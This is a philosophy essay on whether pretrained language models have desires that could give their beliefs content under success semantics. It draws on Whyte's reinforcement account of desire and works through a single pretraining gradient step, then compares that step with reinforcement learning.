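# Whether pretrained language models have desires that could give their beliefs content under success semantics

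## What success semantics says and what a pretrained model is

Success semantics is a theory in the philosophy of mind about the content of mental states, meaning what those states are about. The content of a belief is the condition under which it is true, and the content of a desire is the condition under which it is fulfilled. Philosophers who want to explain minds as part of the natural world have to explain how a brain state comes to have a truth condition. Success semanticists hold that a belief is true under whatever condition would make the believer's actions fulfil the believer's desires.

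In its standard form, the theory therefore gives beliefs only to things that have desires, because without desires there is nothing for their actions to fulfil. This complicates the question of whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, believe anything. In the first stage of its training, such a program learns only to predict how a text continues. It is far from obvious that anything in the result amounts to a desire, or that such a desire would belong to the program rather than to the people who made it.

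### From Ramsey's chicken to Whyte's principle

The idea comes from a short passage by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey in Ramsey and Moore's *Facts and Propositions* (1927). Ramsey imagined a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. We can say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous and mean only that it avoids them. But something has to connect this behaviour with poison in particular, and Ramsey suggested that the connection is usefulness, since the chicken's actions are "useful if, and only if, the caterpillars were actually poisonous". If the caterpillars are harmless, the chicken misses out on food and gains nothing. More generally, a set of actions might count as a belief that *p* if *p* is necessary and sufficient for those actions to be useful, and the belief is true if *p* holds.

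Ramsey wrote about usefulness in the chicken example and said nothing about what the chicken wants, a difference that matters for minds without desires. He then immediately turned to the beliefs he preferred to discuss, those that people express in words, images or other symbols, "consciously asserted or denied". For these he gave a more complicated account in terms of names, feelings of belief and their causes and effects. So Ramsey, in the founding text of success semantics, did not offer his account of the chicken's belief as a theory of sentences, which are most of what people see of a language model.

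In 1990, Jamie Whyte turned the suggestion into a general theory by dropping the restriction to simple beliefs and replacing Ramsey's notion of usefulness with the fulfilment of desires. In the formulation quoted in Nanay's *Success semantics* (2012), a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, for any desire, the action that the belief and the desire would together cause fulfils that desire.

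The word "any" matters because the same belief leads to different actions in people who want different things. The state of the world that makes those actions succeed stays the same across all of them, and Dokic and Engel (2004), in *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, identify the truth condition with this invariant. The word "would" matters because a belief can have a truth condition even if nobody ever acts on it, as Papineau (1993) points out in *Philosophical Naturalism*, where he defends a close relative of Whyte's principle. It is enough that acting on the belief would bring success if the condition held.

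One attraction of the theory is that it explains error simply. Shojaeenejad (2017), in *Success Semantics*, describes someone who sees a cat on a dark night, takes it for a dog and puts out dog food. The person wants to give the animal something it will like. Putting out dog food would have fulfilled this desire if the animal had been a dog, so the belief has the content "that is a dog", even though a cat caused the belief.

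### Why a belief's content depends on a desire

Suppose a path forks, exactly one branch leads to water, and an animal goes left. If it wants water, going left succeeds exactly when the water is on the left, so the animal believes the water is on the left. If it wants to avoid water, going left succeeds exactly when the water is on the right, so the animal believes the water is on the right.

The dependence is easy to write down. Let *a* be the action, *F* the set of outcomes that fulfil the desire, and *w* a possible situation. Then the content that the action reveals is

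{ *w* : doing *a* in *w* leads to an outcome in *F* }.

If there are only two situations, replacing *F* with its opposite also replaces this set with its opposite. The animal's movements, its brain and the fork in the path can all stay the same.

Observing the animal's movements for longer does not by itself settle what it wants and believes. If it arrives at water every day for a month, its tracks fit two descriptions: it wants water and knows where to find it, or it hates water and is wrong every day about where it is. We have good reason to reject the second description, because the animal drinks when it arrives and then stops searching. But that is evidence about what the animal wants, which Whyte's principle for beliefs does not supply.

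*Whyte on desire fulfilment conditions* (Chandler 2006) sets out Whyte's matching principle for desires. A desire's fulfilment condition is the result that any action caused by the desire would be sure to have if the beliefs behind the action were true. This gives sensible answers for the animal. If it goes left believing that water is on the left, and that belief is true, it will reach water, so water is what it wants. If it goes left believing that water is on the right, and that belief is true, it will reach dry ground, so dry ground is what it wants.

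But the two principles are circular, because we need to know what the animal wants to find out what it believes, and vice versa. Papineau compares using them together to solving "a single equation with two unknowns", because both restate one thought, that actions on true beliefs fulfil the desires behind them. This thought restricts which beliefs and desires can go together, but it doesn't settle which pair an agent has. Papineau adds that once we have one assignment of contents that fits, we can produce others by exchanging what the agent's concepts refer to, as long as we make the same exchange in beliefs and desires. For example, if we exchange "water" and "dry ground" throughout our description of the animal at the fork, a thirsty animal with a true belief becomes a water-hating animal with a false one, though its behaviour stays the same.

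Whyte acknowledged this difficulty. In a passage that Chandler quotes, he granted that the two principles "may not on their own give the contents of desires and beliefs". He proposed to find some basic desires whose content does not depend on any belief. Papineau appeals to biology instead, and holds that a desire is fulfilled by the result that evolution selected it for producing. Both repairs first fix the content of some desires and then use it to work out the content of beliefs. Dokic and Engel doubt that an independent account of desires is possible. If they are right, the theory constrains how beliefs and desires can be ascribed together but does not explain either.

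### Two objections to the principle

An action rarely depends on only one belief. Simon Blackburn objected in 2005 that no single fact can guarantee success, because a person who has grasped the fact may still have, as Nanay quotes him, "an indefinite amount of rubbish in her head" that makes the action fail. For example, someone who rightly believes she owns a laptop but wrongly believes it is at home will go home and not find it.

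The usual reply is to compare many actions. Shojaeenejad's example is the belief that a nearby shop is a bakery. Combined with beliefs about opening hours and the price of a loaf, it leads someone to go out and buy bread. Combined with the beliefs that a friend works there and that bakers know recipes, it leads the same person to phone the friend when she wants to learn how to bake. Each set of beliefs has its own success condition, and the condition common to all the sets containing the bakery belief is that the shop is a bakery. Papineau notes that the success condition of any one belief is defined on the assumption that the beliefs alongside it are true, so a belief-by-belief definition would use the notion of truth to explain truth. He avoids this by assigning truth conditions to all of an agent's beliefs at once, as one solves simultaneous equations.

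This seems a good reply, but it works only if a believer's state can combine with many other states, and preferably serve many ends. Otherwise there is too little to compare. Shojaeenejad counts this requirement in the theory's favour, since it explains why tree rings and bacteria have no beliefs. A system with one fixed desire and one kind of action would provide far fewer equations than a person does.

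The other objection has proved harder to answer. Robert Brandom argued in 1994, and Blackburn later agreed, that an action can fail even when every belief behind it is true. In Nanay's example, a person goes to the kitchen cupboard for cookies and is right about where they are, but she can't get them because someone has locked the door. She has never thought about the lock, so she fails because of ignorance rather than a false belief.

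Whyte replies that she did have a false belief. On his view, anyone who acts also believes that nothing stands in the way, and the locked door makes this *no-impediment belief* false. Nanay answers with a dilemma about what this belief is. It might be a belief that people need in order to be moved to act. But people can be moved to act without believing that there is no obstacle, as long as they don't believe that there is one, and they often try things that they think have only a fair chance of working. Or it might be defined as whatever further belief would guarantee success if it were true. Then the principle that true beliefs guarantee success holds only by definition and is empty.

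In one attempt to avoid both horns of the dilemma, Dokic and Engel propose that beliefs about the absence of obstacles are implicit. A person who lifts a glass is thereby in a position to know that it was not glued to the table, whether or not the thought ever occurs to her. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, points out that lifting the glass justifies this belief only when the glass comes up. The original objection was about a person who tries to lift the glass and fails. The principle survives only if she had a false belief, and the proposal does not show that she had one.

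Nanay gives up the guarantee of success. On his version, a correct representation only makes an action more likely to succeed. He applies this to the states that immediately guide a movement, such as reaching for an apple, and argues that these states are not beliefs. González de Prado Salas thinks unforeseen obstacles are a problem even for this version. The tie between truth and success may well have to be looser than Whyte wanted, but something must still determine what counts as success for the system in question. The theory therefore still needs a desire, or something that can do a desire's job.

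### How pretraining makes a language model

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on a great many adjustable numbers called weights. It works on *tokens*, chunks of text that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Given a sequence of tokens, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. For example, after "To be or not to", it might give the highest probability to "be" (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

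These are probabilities about text. A network that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7 after "The capital of France is" does not thereby have a belief of strength 0.7 about France, since the remaining 0.3 may go to continuations such as "a" or "located" that are just as compatible with the facts. Success semantics also does not directly use such numbers. As Dokic and Engel explain, the principle covers full beliefs, the ones a person simply holds true. It first defines a belief's content by what the belief would lead to if its owner held it fully, and degrees of confidence are dealt with afterwards.

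*Pretraining* is the first stage of training, and it uses existing text on an enormous scale. Dolma, a collection that its makers have published in full, contains three trillion tokens, and according to Barolo 85.3 per cent of it comes from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. At each position in a text the network produces its probabilities, and a separate program checks how much probability went to the token that actually comes next. The *loss* is a single number that sums up how badly this has gone. For a text of *N* tokens *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ, and a network with weights *θ*, it is

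*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ log *p*_θ(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over every position *i*. In words, it is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. If "be" got a probability of 0.9, that position contributes about 0.11 (with natural logarithms). If "be" got only 0.01, it contributes about 4.6. Confident mistakes are expensive, and a loss of zero would take complete certainty about every token.

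The updating program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In the simplest version the new weights are

*θ*′ = *θ* − *η*∇*L*(*θ*).

The gradient ∇*L* lists the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the small number *η* sets the step size. The program repeats this step on new pieces of text until the developers stop it.

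After training, the weights are normally frozen. When someone uses the model, the network takes in a text and outputs probabilities for the next token. A sampling program picks a token and adds it to the text, and the longer text goes back in. Each new token changes the network's internal activity. No loss is calculated, because the text being produced has no actual next token to compare the probabilities with, as there was in training.

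Pretraining produces a *base model*, which Millière and Buckner call "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". Given a question, it may produce an answer or four more questions, because lists of questions are also a common kind of text. The assistants that the public uses have also gone through *post-training*, in which developers adjust the weights using examples of good responses, people's rankings of different answers, or rewards for completing tasks. Post-training is an obvious place to look for something like a desire to help. Base models are a harder but in some ways cleaner case, because they have had no post-training and any desires they have must come from learning to predict text.

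### Three possible owners of a goal

People often say that a language model is trying to predict the next token. They could be describing any of three things.

It could be about the designers, who clearly have desires. They want the loss to go down, mostly because they want a system that is useful, profitable or scientifically interesting, and lowering the loss has turned out to be a good way to get one.

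It could also be about the *training process*, meaning the data, the loss function and the weight-updating program together. This process has a goal in at least a thin sense, since it reliably reduces the loss. It is unclear whether this is any more of a desire than a river's tendency to reach the sea.

It could also be about the trained network, the function with finished weights that runs when someone enters a prompt. The dispute is about this network's beliefs, but its goal is the hardest to establish. Even if a process selected something for an effect, that thing may not want the effect. Papineau gives the example of people who go on eating chocolate after learning that it does nothing for their reproductive success. Natural selection shaped their desires, and it gave them a desire for chocolate itself.

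Millière and Buckner argue that sceptics who deny that language models can reason commit the *redescription fallacy*. The fallacy is to infer that predicting tokens is all the models do, because developers pretrain them to minimise prediction error. Millière and Buckner object that this confuses the objective that shaped a system with a full description of what the system does. Their objection applies equally to the argument that a network trained this way must want its predictions to be accurate. The network may want this, but the training objective alone cannot show that it does.

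Whyte's principle concerns a belief and a desire that combine to cause an action. The designers' desire for a low loss helps explain why the network exists, but it does not combine with any state inside the network to produce a token such as "be". The updating program is no longer running when the network produces the token, so it cannot supply the desire either. Of the three owners, this leaves only the network, so a base model can have beliefs by this standard only if at least one desire is at work in the network itself.

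## A desire for cherries: how a desire gets its content

To tell whether a network has a desire, we need a way to identify which internal states are desires and what they are desires for. It can't rely on beliefs, because that would bring back the circle. The animal at the fork drank and then stopped searching, which told us what it wanted. In 1991 Jamie Whyte built an account of desire on this kind of evidence.

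### Switching a desire off

Bertrand Russell proposed a simpler account in 1921, on which a desire is for whatever makes it go away. A hungry person looks for food until she has eaten, and then her hunger stops affecting what she does, so it was a desire for food. Russell's account doesn't mention beliefs, which success semantics requires because it uses the content of desires to explain the content of beliefs.

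A desire can disappear without being satisfied, an objection that Shojaeenejad credits to Ludwig Wittgenstein. For example, a hard blow to the stomach can end hunger. Chandler points out that a glass of sour milk can too, and that a lifetime of failure can end a strong ambition.

Whyte's answer was to bring in learning. In Chandler's reconstruction, a desire *D* is for an outcome *G* if two things hold:

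- *D* causes some action *A*, *A* brings about *G*, and *G* switches *D* off.
- Switching *D* off in this way makes *D* more likely to cause *A* in the future.

Suppose you crave chocolate, go to the fridge and find some. Eating it ends the craving and makes you more likely to go to the fridge the next time you crave chocolate. Sour milk may end your hunger, but it won't make you reach for sour milk the next time you are hungry. An outcome gives a desire *reinforcing satisfaction* when it ends the desire and strengthens the behaviour that led to the outcome. Whyte's *basic desires* are the ones whose content we can work out from what gives them reinforcing satisfaction.

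The same desire must cause the behaviour that is strengthened. Shojaeenejad imagines someone who loses her appetite at midnight by watching disgusting videos. She might watch them again the next night because she wants to stop feeling hungry so late. The videos then satisfy her desire to be rid of the hunger, but the hunger is still a desire for food.

Whyte meant the account to cover what would happen as well as what has happened. Fred Dretske's similar 1988 theory relied on an animal's actual history of learning. Shojaeenejad compares the two using *swampman*, an imaginary duplicate of a living person that comes into existence by chance. Swampman has learned nothing yet, but if sitting in a chair made it comfortable, it would become more likely to sit down again. Whyte can therefore credit it with a desire for comfort in its first few seconds, because his account depends on how swampman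 would change if it became comfortable rather than on its past.

Some desires seem to survive fulfilment. A person who wants a cup of tea may drink one and want more. Whyte replies that her desire for the first cup has gone and that she now wants another, or wanted it all along. This seems right. Whyte accepts, however, that his account does not cover some other desires. A person's desire to be cremated does not go away because the cremation has taken place, at least not in a way she could learn from. The same is true of a wish for one's distant descendants to prosper. Whyte calls such desires non-basic and hopes to work out their content from beliefs, once basic desires have given those beliefs content.

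### Two problems with cherries

Whyte treated the desire for cherries as a clear case of a basic desire. He then noticed that his definition could give even this desire the wrong content.

Suppose a woman wants some cherries, and someone slips a few into her handbag while she isn't looking. She now has cherries, so her desire is fulfilled. But if she never finds out, she gets no reinforcing satisfaction, because having the cherries does nothing to strengthen whatever she did that led to her getting them, such as walking up to the person who gave them to her.

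The opposite can also happen. Suppose she wants to eat real cherries because she thinks they are healthier than imitations, but she can't taste the difference. If a seller gives her imitations, eating them switches off her desire and makes her more likely to order from the same seller again. By the definition, imitation cherries are then at least part of what she wanted, even though she wanted real ones and didn't get them.

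Whyte revised the account so that a basic desire is for whatever would satisfy it in this way under *normal conditions*. But if normal conditions are those in which only fulfilment brings reinforcing satisfaction, the account assumes the notion of fulfilment it is meant to explain. "Normal" can't mean "usual" either, because mistakes can be usual. If every greengrocer in town sold imitation cherries, they would usually satisfy a person who wanted real ones.

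Whyte therefore appealed to better perception. The outcome must be one that would still switch off the desire and strengthen the behaviour however much the agent's senses improved. Imitation cherries fail this condition because, with a good enough palate, the woman would notice the difference and stop buying them. With sharp enough senses, she would also notice the cherries in her handbag.

Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that this is still circular, because "assumptions have to be made about what I want" (quoted in Shojaeenejad) to decide what counts as an improvement in someone's senses. Whyte could reply by defining an improvement as any increase in the ability to respond differently to different states of the world, a definition that doesn't mention wants.

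But this reply allows too many improvements to the woman's senses. What she would do if she could tell cherries from imitations matters a great deal to her present desire for cherries, but what she would do if she could tell microscopic events apart does not. We know which ability matters only because we already know that she wants cherries. Better senses might also change what she wants. Someone who now enjoys cherries of almost any acidity might, with a finer palate, come to want only a narrow range. The definition would then give the content of her new desire instead of the old one. To rule out improvements that change the desire, we would again have to know what the desire was. So I think Hattiangadi's charge stands, even though Whyte can avoid the most obvious form of circularity.

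Shojaeenejad adds a case that better perception could not fix. Someone who wants cherries is paralysed, and a machine puts cherries in her mouth, works her jaws and makes her swallow. She has eaten cherries, but she did nothing that eating them could reinforce.

### From cherries to the taste of cherries

Both of Whyte's problem cases depend on what the woman believes. In one, she goes on wanting cherries because she doesn't know they are in her bag, and in the other, she stops wanting them because she thinks she has eaten some. This suggests that the desire for cherries is not basic. A better candidate for a basic desire is a *sensory inclination*, one of the simple urges, likes and dislikes that come with hunger, thirst, itches, pleasure and pain. It aims at a state of the agent herself, such as the taste of cherries or the end of an itch.

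Shojaeenejad defends Whyte's definition by restricting it to desires of this kind, called "immediate desires". An imitation cherry that tastes exactly like a real one does give her the taste of cherries. If she wants the taste, she has not been deceived, and the definition does not need to mention normal conditions. The taste satisfies her desire whether or not she has any belief about it. An infant may have no beliefs about its own experiences, but a pleasant taste can still end its craving and reinforce whatever it did to get the taste. An adult may even be wrong about what she craves. She may think that only real cherries will satisfy her, then discover from her own behaviour that imitations satisfy her just as well.

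Reinforcement can even work against a belief. Suppose someone would bet money that a certain action won't produce the taste of cherries. If she does it anyway and the taste follows, she may become inclined to do it again despite her belief.

As in the feeding machine case, someone could produce the taste by stimulating her brain directly while she did nothing. For this reason Shojaeenejad requires only that the taste *tend* to reinforce whatever behaviour led to it. No behaviour led to the taste here, but if she could bring on the stimulation by pressing a button, she would become more likely to press it.

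A further difficulty is that sensations may themselves be about something. A pain in the foot arguably represents damage to the foot, so a theory that starts from pain may already assume the kind of content it is meant to explain. One could leave the content of sensations to a separate theory. Shojaeenejad also suggests that an immediate desire need not be for an experience. It must be for a state of the system itself, because the mechanism that switches the desire off has to detect its object directly, not through an outside sign that might mislead it. But that state need not be conscious or represent anything. If this is right, a thing without feelings could in principle have immediate desires.

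I think a more serious gap is that Whyte's definition fits desires for something to happen or stop much better than desires for something to continue. Someone in a warm bath wants the warmth to continue, and its continuing doesn't end her desire. Many of the simplest likes seem to be of this second sort.

### Building up from sensations

A theory that stopped at tastes and itches would explain very little of a human mind. Shojaeenejad therefore adds beliefs and further desires in levels:

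| Level | What fixes its content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 desires | the outcome that gives them reinforcing satisfaction | for the taste of cherries |
| Level-1 beliefs | the success of actions they cause together with level-1 desires | that the juice in the fridge tastes of cherries |
| Level-2 desires | what their actions would bring about if the level-1 beliefs behind them were true | for there to be a bottle of such juice in the fridge |
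| Level-2 beliefs | the success of actions they cause together with desires of levels 1 and 2 | that a certain supermarket sells the juice |

The same two steps can then be repeated indefinitely. Beliefs at level *n* get their content from desires at levels 1 to *n*, and desires at level *n* + 1 get theirs from beliefs at levels 1 to *n*. No state's content depends on a state above it, so the account is not circular. Shojaeenejad also adopts Nanay's idea of making success more likely and applies it to beliefs in general.

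From level 2 upwards, people can be wrong about whether they have got what they wanted. If the woman unknowingly stocks her fridge with juice that tastes nothing like cherries, her level-2 desire may go away without being fulfilled. This isn't a problem for the theory, because reinforcing satisfaction no longer helps determine that desire's content.

José Luis Bermúdez doubted in 2003 that success semantics could reach the more complicated beliefs of people who use language, because so many of these beliefs have little direct connection to action. Shojaeenejad replies that they can affect action in combination with other beliefs. A belief about general relativity doesn't lead anyone to act by itself, but together with beliefs about satellite engineering it helps people build a navigation system that gives accurate positions. Shojaeenejad thus explains how a belief remote from action could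 affect success, but does not work out the content of such a belief level by level, and leaves detailed examples to later work.

### Chandler's objection

Chandler argued in 2006 that Whyte's own version of this plan fails at the first belief whose content it tries to find. Suppose we know from reinforcement that a certain desire is for water, and we want to find the content of a belief that acts together with it. Either this belief also acts together with desires whose content we don't yet know, or it doesn't.

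If the belief acts only with desires whose content we already know, we can work out what the belief is about, but we can't use it to learn about any further desire, and the construction stops. If it also acts with other desires, we can't work out even what the belief is about. Whyte's principle covers *any* desire the belief acts with, so to apply it we would first need the content of all those desires, including the ones we hoped to learn about from the belief.

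This is a good objection to the plan as Whyte stated it. Shojaeenejad doesn't mention Chandler, but the levels change the part of the plan that the objection targets. At level 1, only success in fulfilling level-1 desires fixes a belief's content. The belief that the juice tastes of cherries may also help the woman keep her fridge stocked, but we can ignore that desire when we work out what the belief is about, so the building-up can start.

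A content worked out from a few desires will also fit the rest, because of how level-2 desires are defined. A level-2 desire is for whatever its actions would bring about if the level-1 beliefs behind them were true. So when those beliefs are true, the actions bring about what the desire is for. Whyte's "any desire" therefore holds for level-2 desires too once they have their contents, although the account couldn't start from it.

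The levels deal less well with another doubt, which Chandler raises in a footnote. True beliefs often ensure that an action brings about much more than the agent cares about. When the woman buys juice, she also ends up with less money. We can rule out the loss of money, because a desire's content has to be a result common to all the actions it would cause, and the same desire might have led her to accept a bottle from a neighbour. But all those actions take some time and effort, which she doesn't want to spend.

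The lowest level may also be limited in what it can represent. Real cherries and perfect imitations would satisfy a desire for a taste equally well, so beliefs that get their content from that desire can't be about one rather than the other. If a scientist kept the woman's brain alive in a vat and a computer supplied the same sensations in response to the same attempted movements, her level-1 beliefs would be about whatever in the computer produced the sensations. To care about real cherries, she would need beliefs about causes and hidden differences, and Shojaeenejad leaves open how the higher levels would supply them. I think the levels answer Chandler's main objection, but it remains to be shown that they can account for the desire for cherries that Whyte began with.

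### A four-part test

The definition of a basic desire gives us a test that we can apply to a system without first knowing what it believes:

1. The system has an internal state that is active at some times and not at others.
2. When the state is active, it causes behaviour.
3. Some outcome switches the state off.
4. When that outcome switches the state off, the behaviour that led to the outcome grows stronger, so that the state is more likely to cause it when next active.

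If all four hold, the state is a basic desire for that outcome. Hunger in a rat that learns to press a lever for food easily meets all four. The hunger comes and goes, it sets the rat moving, food ends it, and the next time the rat is hungry it goes to the lever sooner.

A simple thermostat passes three parts of the test. When the room is cold, it enters a state that turns on the heater, and warmth ends that state. But it turns on the heater the same way every time, so its tendency to do so hasn't grown stronger. A river that cuts a deeper bed becomes more likely to take the same course again, but reaching the sea doesn't end any state inside it.

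All four parts also have to occur within one system. A vending machine might signal for more stock whenever a shelf is empty. The delivery switches off the signal, and the driver, pleased to have found a quick route, takes it again next time. Here a state causes behaviour and an outcome ends that state, but the driver does the learning, so it can't give the machine a basic desire for stock.

Some desires fail this test, such as the wish to be cremated and perhaps the wish for a warm bath to continue. But on Whyte's theory, the wish to be cremated gets its content from beliefs, which get theirs from basic desires. If no state in a system passes the test, the theory can't give content to any of the system's beliefs or desires. Anyone who still wants to credit the system with desires will need another account of their content, such as Papineau's, which appeals to what selection favoured.

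## One training step: whether the model wants a lower loss

If a base model wants anything, the obvious candidate is a lower loss, since every pretraining step is meant to reduce it. A single step is simple enough to follow from beginning to end.

### One update on one sentence

Suppose the training data contain the sentence "The Danube flows through Vienna", and "Vienna" is one token. The network receives "The Danube flows through" and gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.25. The other 0.75 goes to continuations such as "ten", "the" and "Budapest". A separate program looks up the next token in the text, "Vienna", and computes a loss of −ln 0.25 = 1.386.

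The updating program, or *optimiser*, then works backwards from the loss. The network computes its probabilities from scores, one for each token. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score as that token's probability, minus one if that token comes next. For "Vienna" the slope is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75. If "Budapest" has a probability of 0.10, its slope is +0.10. To lower the loss, the score for "Vienna" has to go up and all the others have to come down, with larger decreases for likelier tokens. The optimiser can't set the scores directly, because the network computes them afresh for each text, so it adjusts the weights that produced them.

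Suppose the network receives the same four words again and gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.40. The loss has fallen to −ln 0.40 = 0.916. A real step would be much smaller and would average over many tokens.

The network's next input contains "Vienna" whatever it predicts, even if it had given "Budapest" a probability of 0.99. Engineers call this *teacher forcing*. Ordinary pretraining doesn't sample a token from the probabilities, so the network never produces a single guess.

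The loss values, 1.386 and 0.916, are also never inputs to the network. It has already produced its probabilities when the other program compares them with the text. When it then processes the word "Vienna", it may register that the word was unexpected, but it can do that just as well after training, when a user types the sentence and nobody is computing a loss. Finally, the optimiser, rather than the network, changes the weights.

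### Applying the four-part test

The test for a basic desire begins with an internal state that is active only some of the time. The loss can't be this state because it is outside the network, and the weights can't be because they are always there. The network's activity comes and goes as it processes text, and part of it may correspond to something like "a place name is due". So the network has states of the right general kind, though nothing in the training step links any of them to the loss.

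The state must also cause behaviour. If assigning probabilities to tokens counts as behaviour, the network's activity meets this condition, but the loss does not, because it is calculated after the prediction.

The first problem is the requirement that some outcome switch the state off, as eating ends a rat's hunger. No state in the network ends because the loss falls from 1.386 to 0.916. The network's activity on the Danube sentence ended when it finished processing the sentence, and would have ended at the same moment if the loss had been 0.01 or 10. A base model then receives the next piece of text, however well it predicted the last one.

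The remaining requirement is that the outcome strengthen the behaviour that led to it. The lower loss doesn't meet this requirement, even though the network has become more inclined to predict "Vienna". When a rat presses a lever and gets food, the food strengthens the pressing that came before it. In the training step, the optimiser changes the weights and the loss falls as a result, so the lower loss can't be what strengthened the prediction. The update also makes the network less likely to repeat what it did, which was to give "Vienna" a probability of 0.25.

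### Gradient descent as reinforcement

Someone who thinks the model wants a lower loss can reply that this description is misleading, because gradient descent is really reinforcement. In *reinforcement learning*, a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned them. We could train the same network this way by having it sample a token from its own probabilities and giving it a reward of 1 for "Vienna" and 0 for anything else.

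Let *p* be the probability of "Vienna". The expected reward is then also *p*. The *policy gradient* method moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, which is ∇*p*. Since the loss *L* is −log *p*, and the gradient of log *p* is ∇*p*/*p*,

∇*p* = *p* ∇log *p* = −*p* ∇*L*.

Pretraining moves the weights in the direction −∇*L*, which is also the direction of the expected reward update. With the same step size, the expected reward step is *p* times as long as the pretraining step. The pretraining step is therefore four times as long as the expected reward step at *p* = 0.25, and two and a half times as long at *p* = 0.40.

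The factor arises because the network trained by reward draws "Vienna" only one time in four and gets the full update only then. If it draws any other token, it gets no reward and doesn't change. The pretraining step makes the full update every time, because the program already has the right answer and doesn't need the network to draw it.

*Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes the same conversion in the other direction. Ordinary pretraining is exactly a policy gradient if the reward is 1/*p* instead of 1 for the right token and zero for every other token. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) derives a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, the later training on example answers, and then cancels the 1/*p* factor by multiplying each token's loss by its probability. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with this change raised its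 average score on five mathematics benchmarks by 15.66 points, compared with 2.09 for standard fine-tuning.

The factor *p* doesn't change the direction of the Danube update, but a real step adds up the updates for many tokens, and weighting each by its own *p* changes the direction of the sum. The two rules also push the network towards different probabilities. Suppose that after some phrase the training texts have "Vienna" 60 per cent of the time and "Budapest" 40 per cent. Pretraining pushes the network towards probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A fixed reward of 1 pushes it towards a probability of 1 for "Vienna", because always choosing the more common token gets the most reward.

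The reply does show that nobody can deny desires to base models merely because their training involved no reinforcement, while granting them to networks trained by reward. The arithmetic of the two kinds of training is too similar. But the equation describes how weights change. Nothing in it corresponds to a state in the network that a low loss would switch off, and a network trained by explicit reward would need such a state too. Wu, Zhou and colleagues offer the reinforcement reading "solely as a theoretical lens". The converted reward also doesn't look much like a measure of desire, because the same success counts for less as the network improves. The reward is 4 when the network gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.25, and 2.5 when it gives 0.40.

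A more ambitious version of the reply puts the reward inside the network. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse Q-learning, a method for inferring rewards that would explain an expert's behaviour. On their account, the fine-tuned network implicitly contains a reward for each token. They extracted these rewards and used them to train the network further, which made it better at following instructions.

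The rewards that Li and colleagues found are for writing what the expert would write. At most they would suggest a desire to write like the examples, which is different from a desire for a low loss. It is also easy to find an objective that fits a system's behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, point out that the objective of behaving like a bottle cap fits even a bottle cap. The rewards are far more useful than that objective, but it was the researchers who used them.

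### What makes an outcome rewarding

Some philosophers connect desire with learning but don't require that anything switch the desire off. If they are right, the network's clearest failure on Whyte's test doesn't matter.

According to Fred Dretske's 1988 account, a desire is a state that makes an outcome reinforcing. Food strengthens lever-pressing in a hungry rat but hardly strengthens it in a rat that has just eaten, so the hunger is a desire for food. In the Danube example, we have to ask what makes matching the text strengthen the prediction of "Vienna".

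The loss function determines what training reinforces. Suppose an engineer puts a minus sign in front of it and leaves the network alone. The network assigns "Vienna" the same probability of 0.25 on the same sentence, with the same internal activity, but the update now makes "Vienna" less likely. By contrast, we would have to change something about the rat to turn food from a reward into a punishment for it. The engineer reverses what is reinforcing by changing only the loss function, so the state that Dretske's account requires is not in the network.

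Timothy Schroeder developed Dretske's idea into a full theory of desire in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) summarizes its central claim, which is that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. In people and other animals, Schroeder identifies the mechanism with the brain system that releases dopamine. Action and pleasure are normal effects of desire but not essential to it, so a creature that could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days. Many people find this implausible, as the entry notes, but it means a language model could count as having desires more easily under Schroeder's theory than under most others.

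Pretraining involves learning, and the loss, 1.386, arguably represents how well the prediction went. But on Schroeder's theory, whatever has a desire must itself use the representation, and the network doesn't use this number for anything.

One could object that this depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The brain's reward system is also distinct from the areas whose connections it changes, so perhaps the loss program is the network's reward system, running as separate software. That's a fair objection, since location alone shouldn't decide who wants what. But the way the parts work together counts against it. A brain's reward system responds to representations that the rest of the brain forms, for example that a friend is well. The loss program uses only a list of probabilities and the right token, so learning can go ahead even if the network represents nothing as an outcome to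 aim for. Engineers can also delete the loss program after training without changing any of the network's predictions.

### Outputs that don't affect later inputs

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a different reason for denying that networks trained like this have goals. Butlin starts from Dretske's theory of action, which is much easier to satisfy than Dretske's account of desire. The theory requires an internal state that is correlated with a feature of the environment, and the state must have come to cause the behaviour through learning, partly because of that correlation. For example, a bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets these requirements.

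Butlin points out that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, also meets Dretske's conditions. Some pattern in the network is correlated with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern cause the label "panda". A base model would meet them in the same way, through whatever pattern is correlated with text about the Danube. Butlin takes the AlexNet case as a sign that the conditions are too weak, because AlexNet performs a function but doesn't pursue anything.

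According to Butlin, AlexNet lacks learning that is sensitive to *instrumental value*, meaning what an output makes possible later. DQN, which learned to play Atari games by reinforcement, has it. A move may score nothing and still lead to a position where points are available. DQN's learning rule passes credit for the points back to the earlier move, so DQN comes to make the move because of what follows. AlexNet's labels have no effect on which picture it sees next, so it could never learn to choose a label because of what follows.

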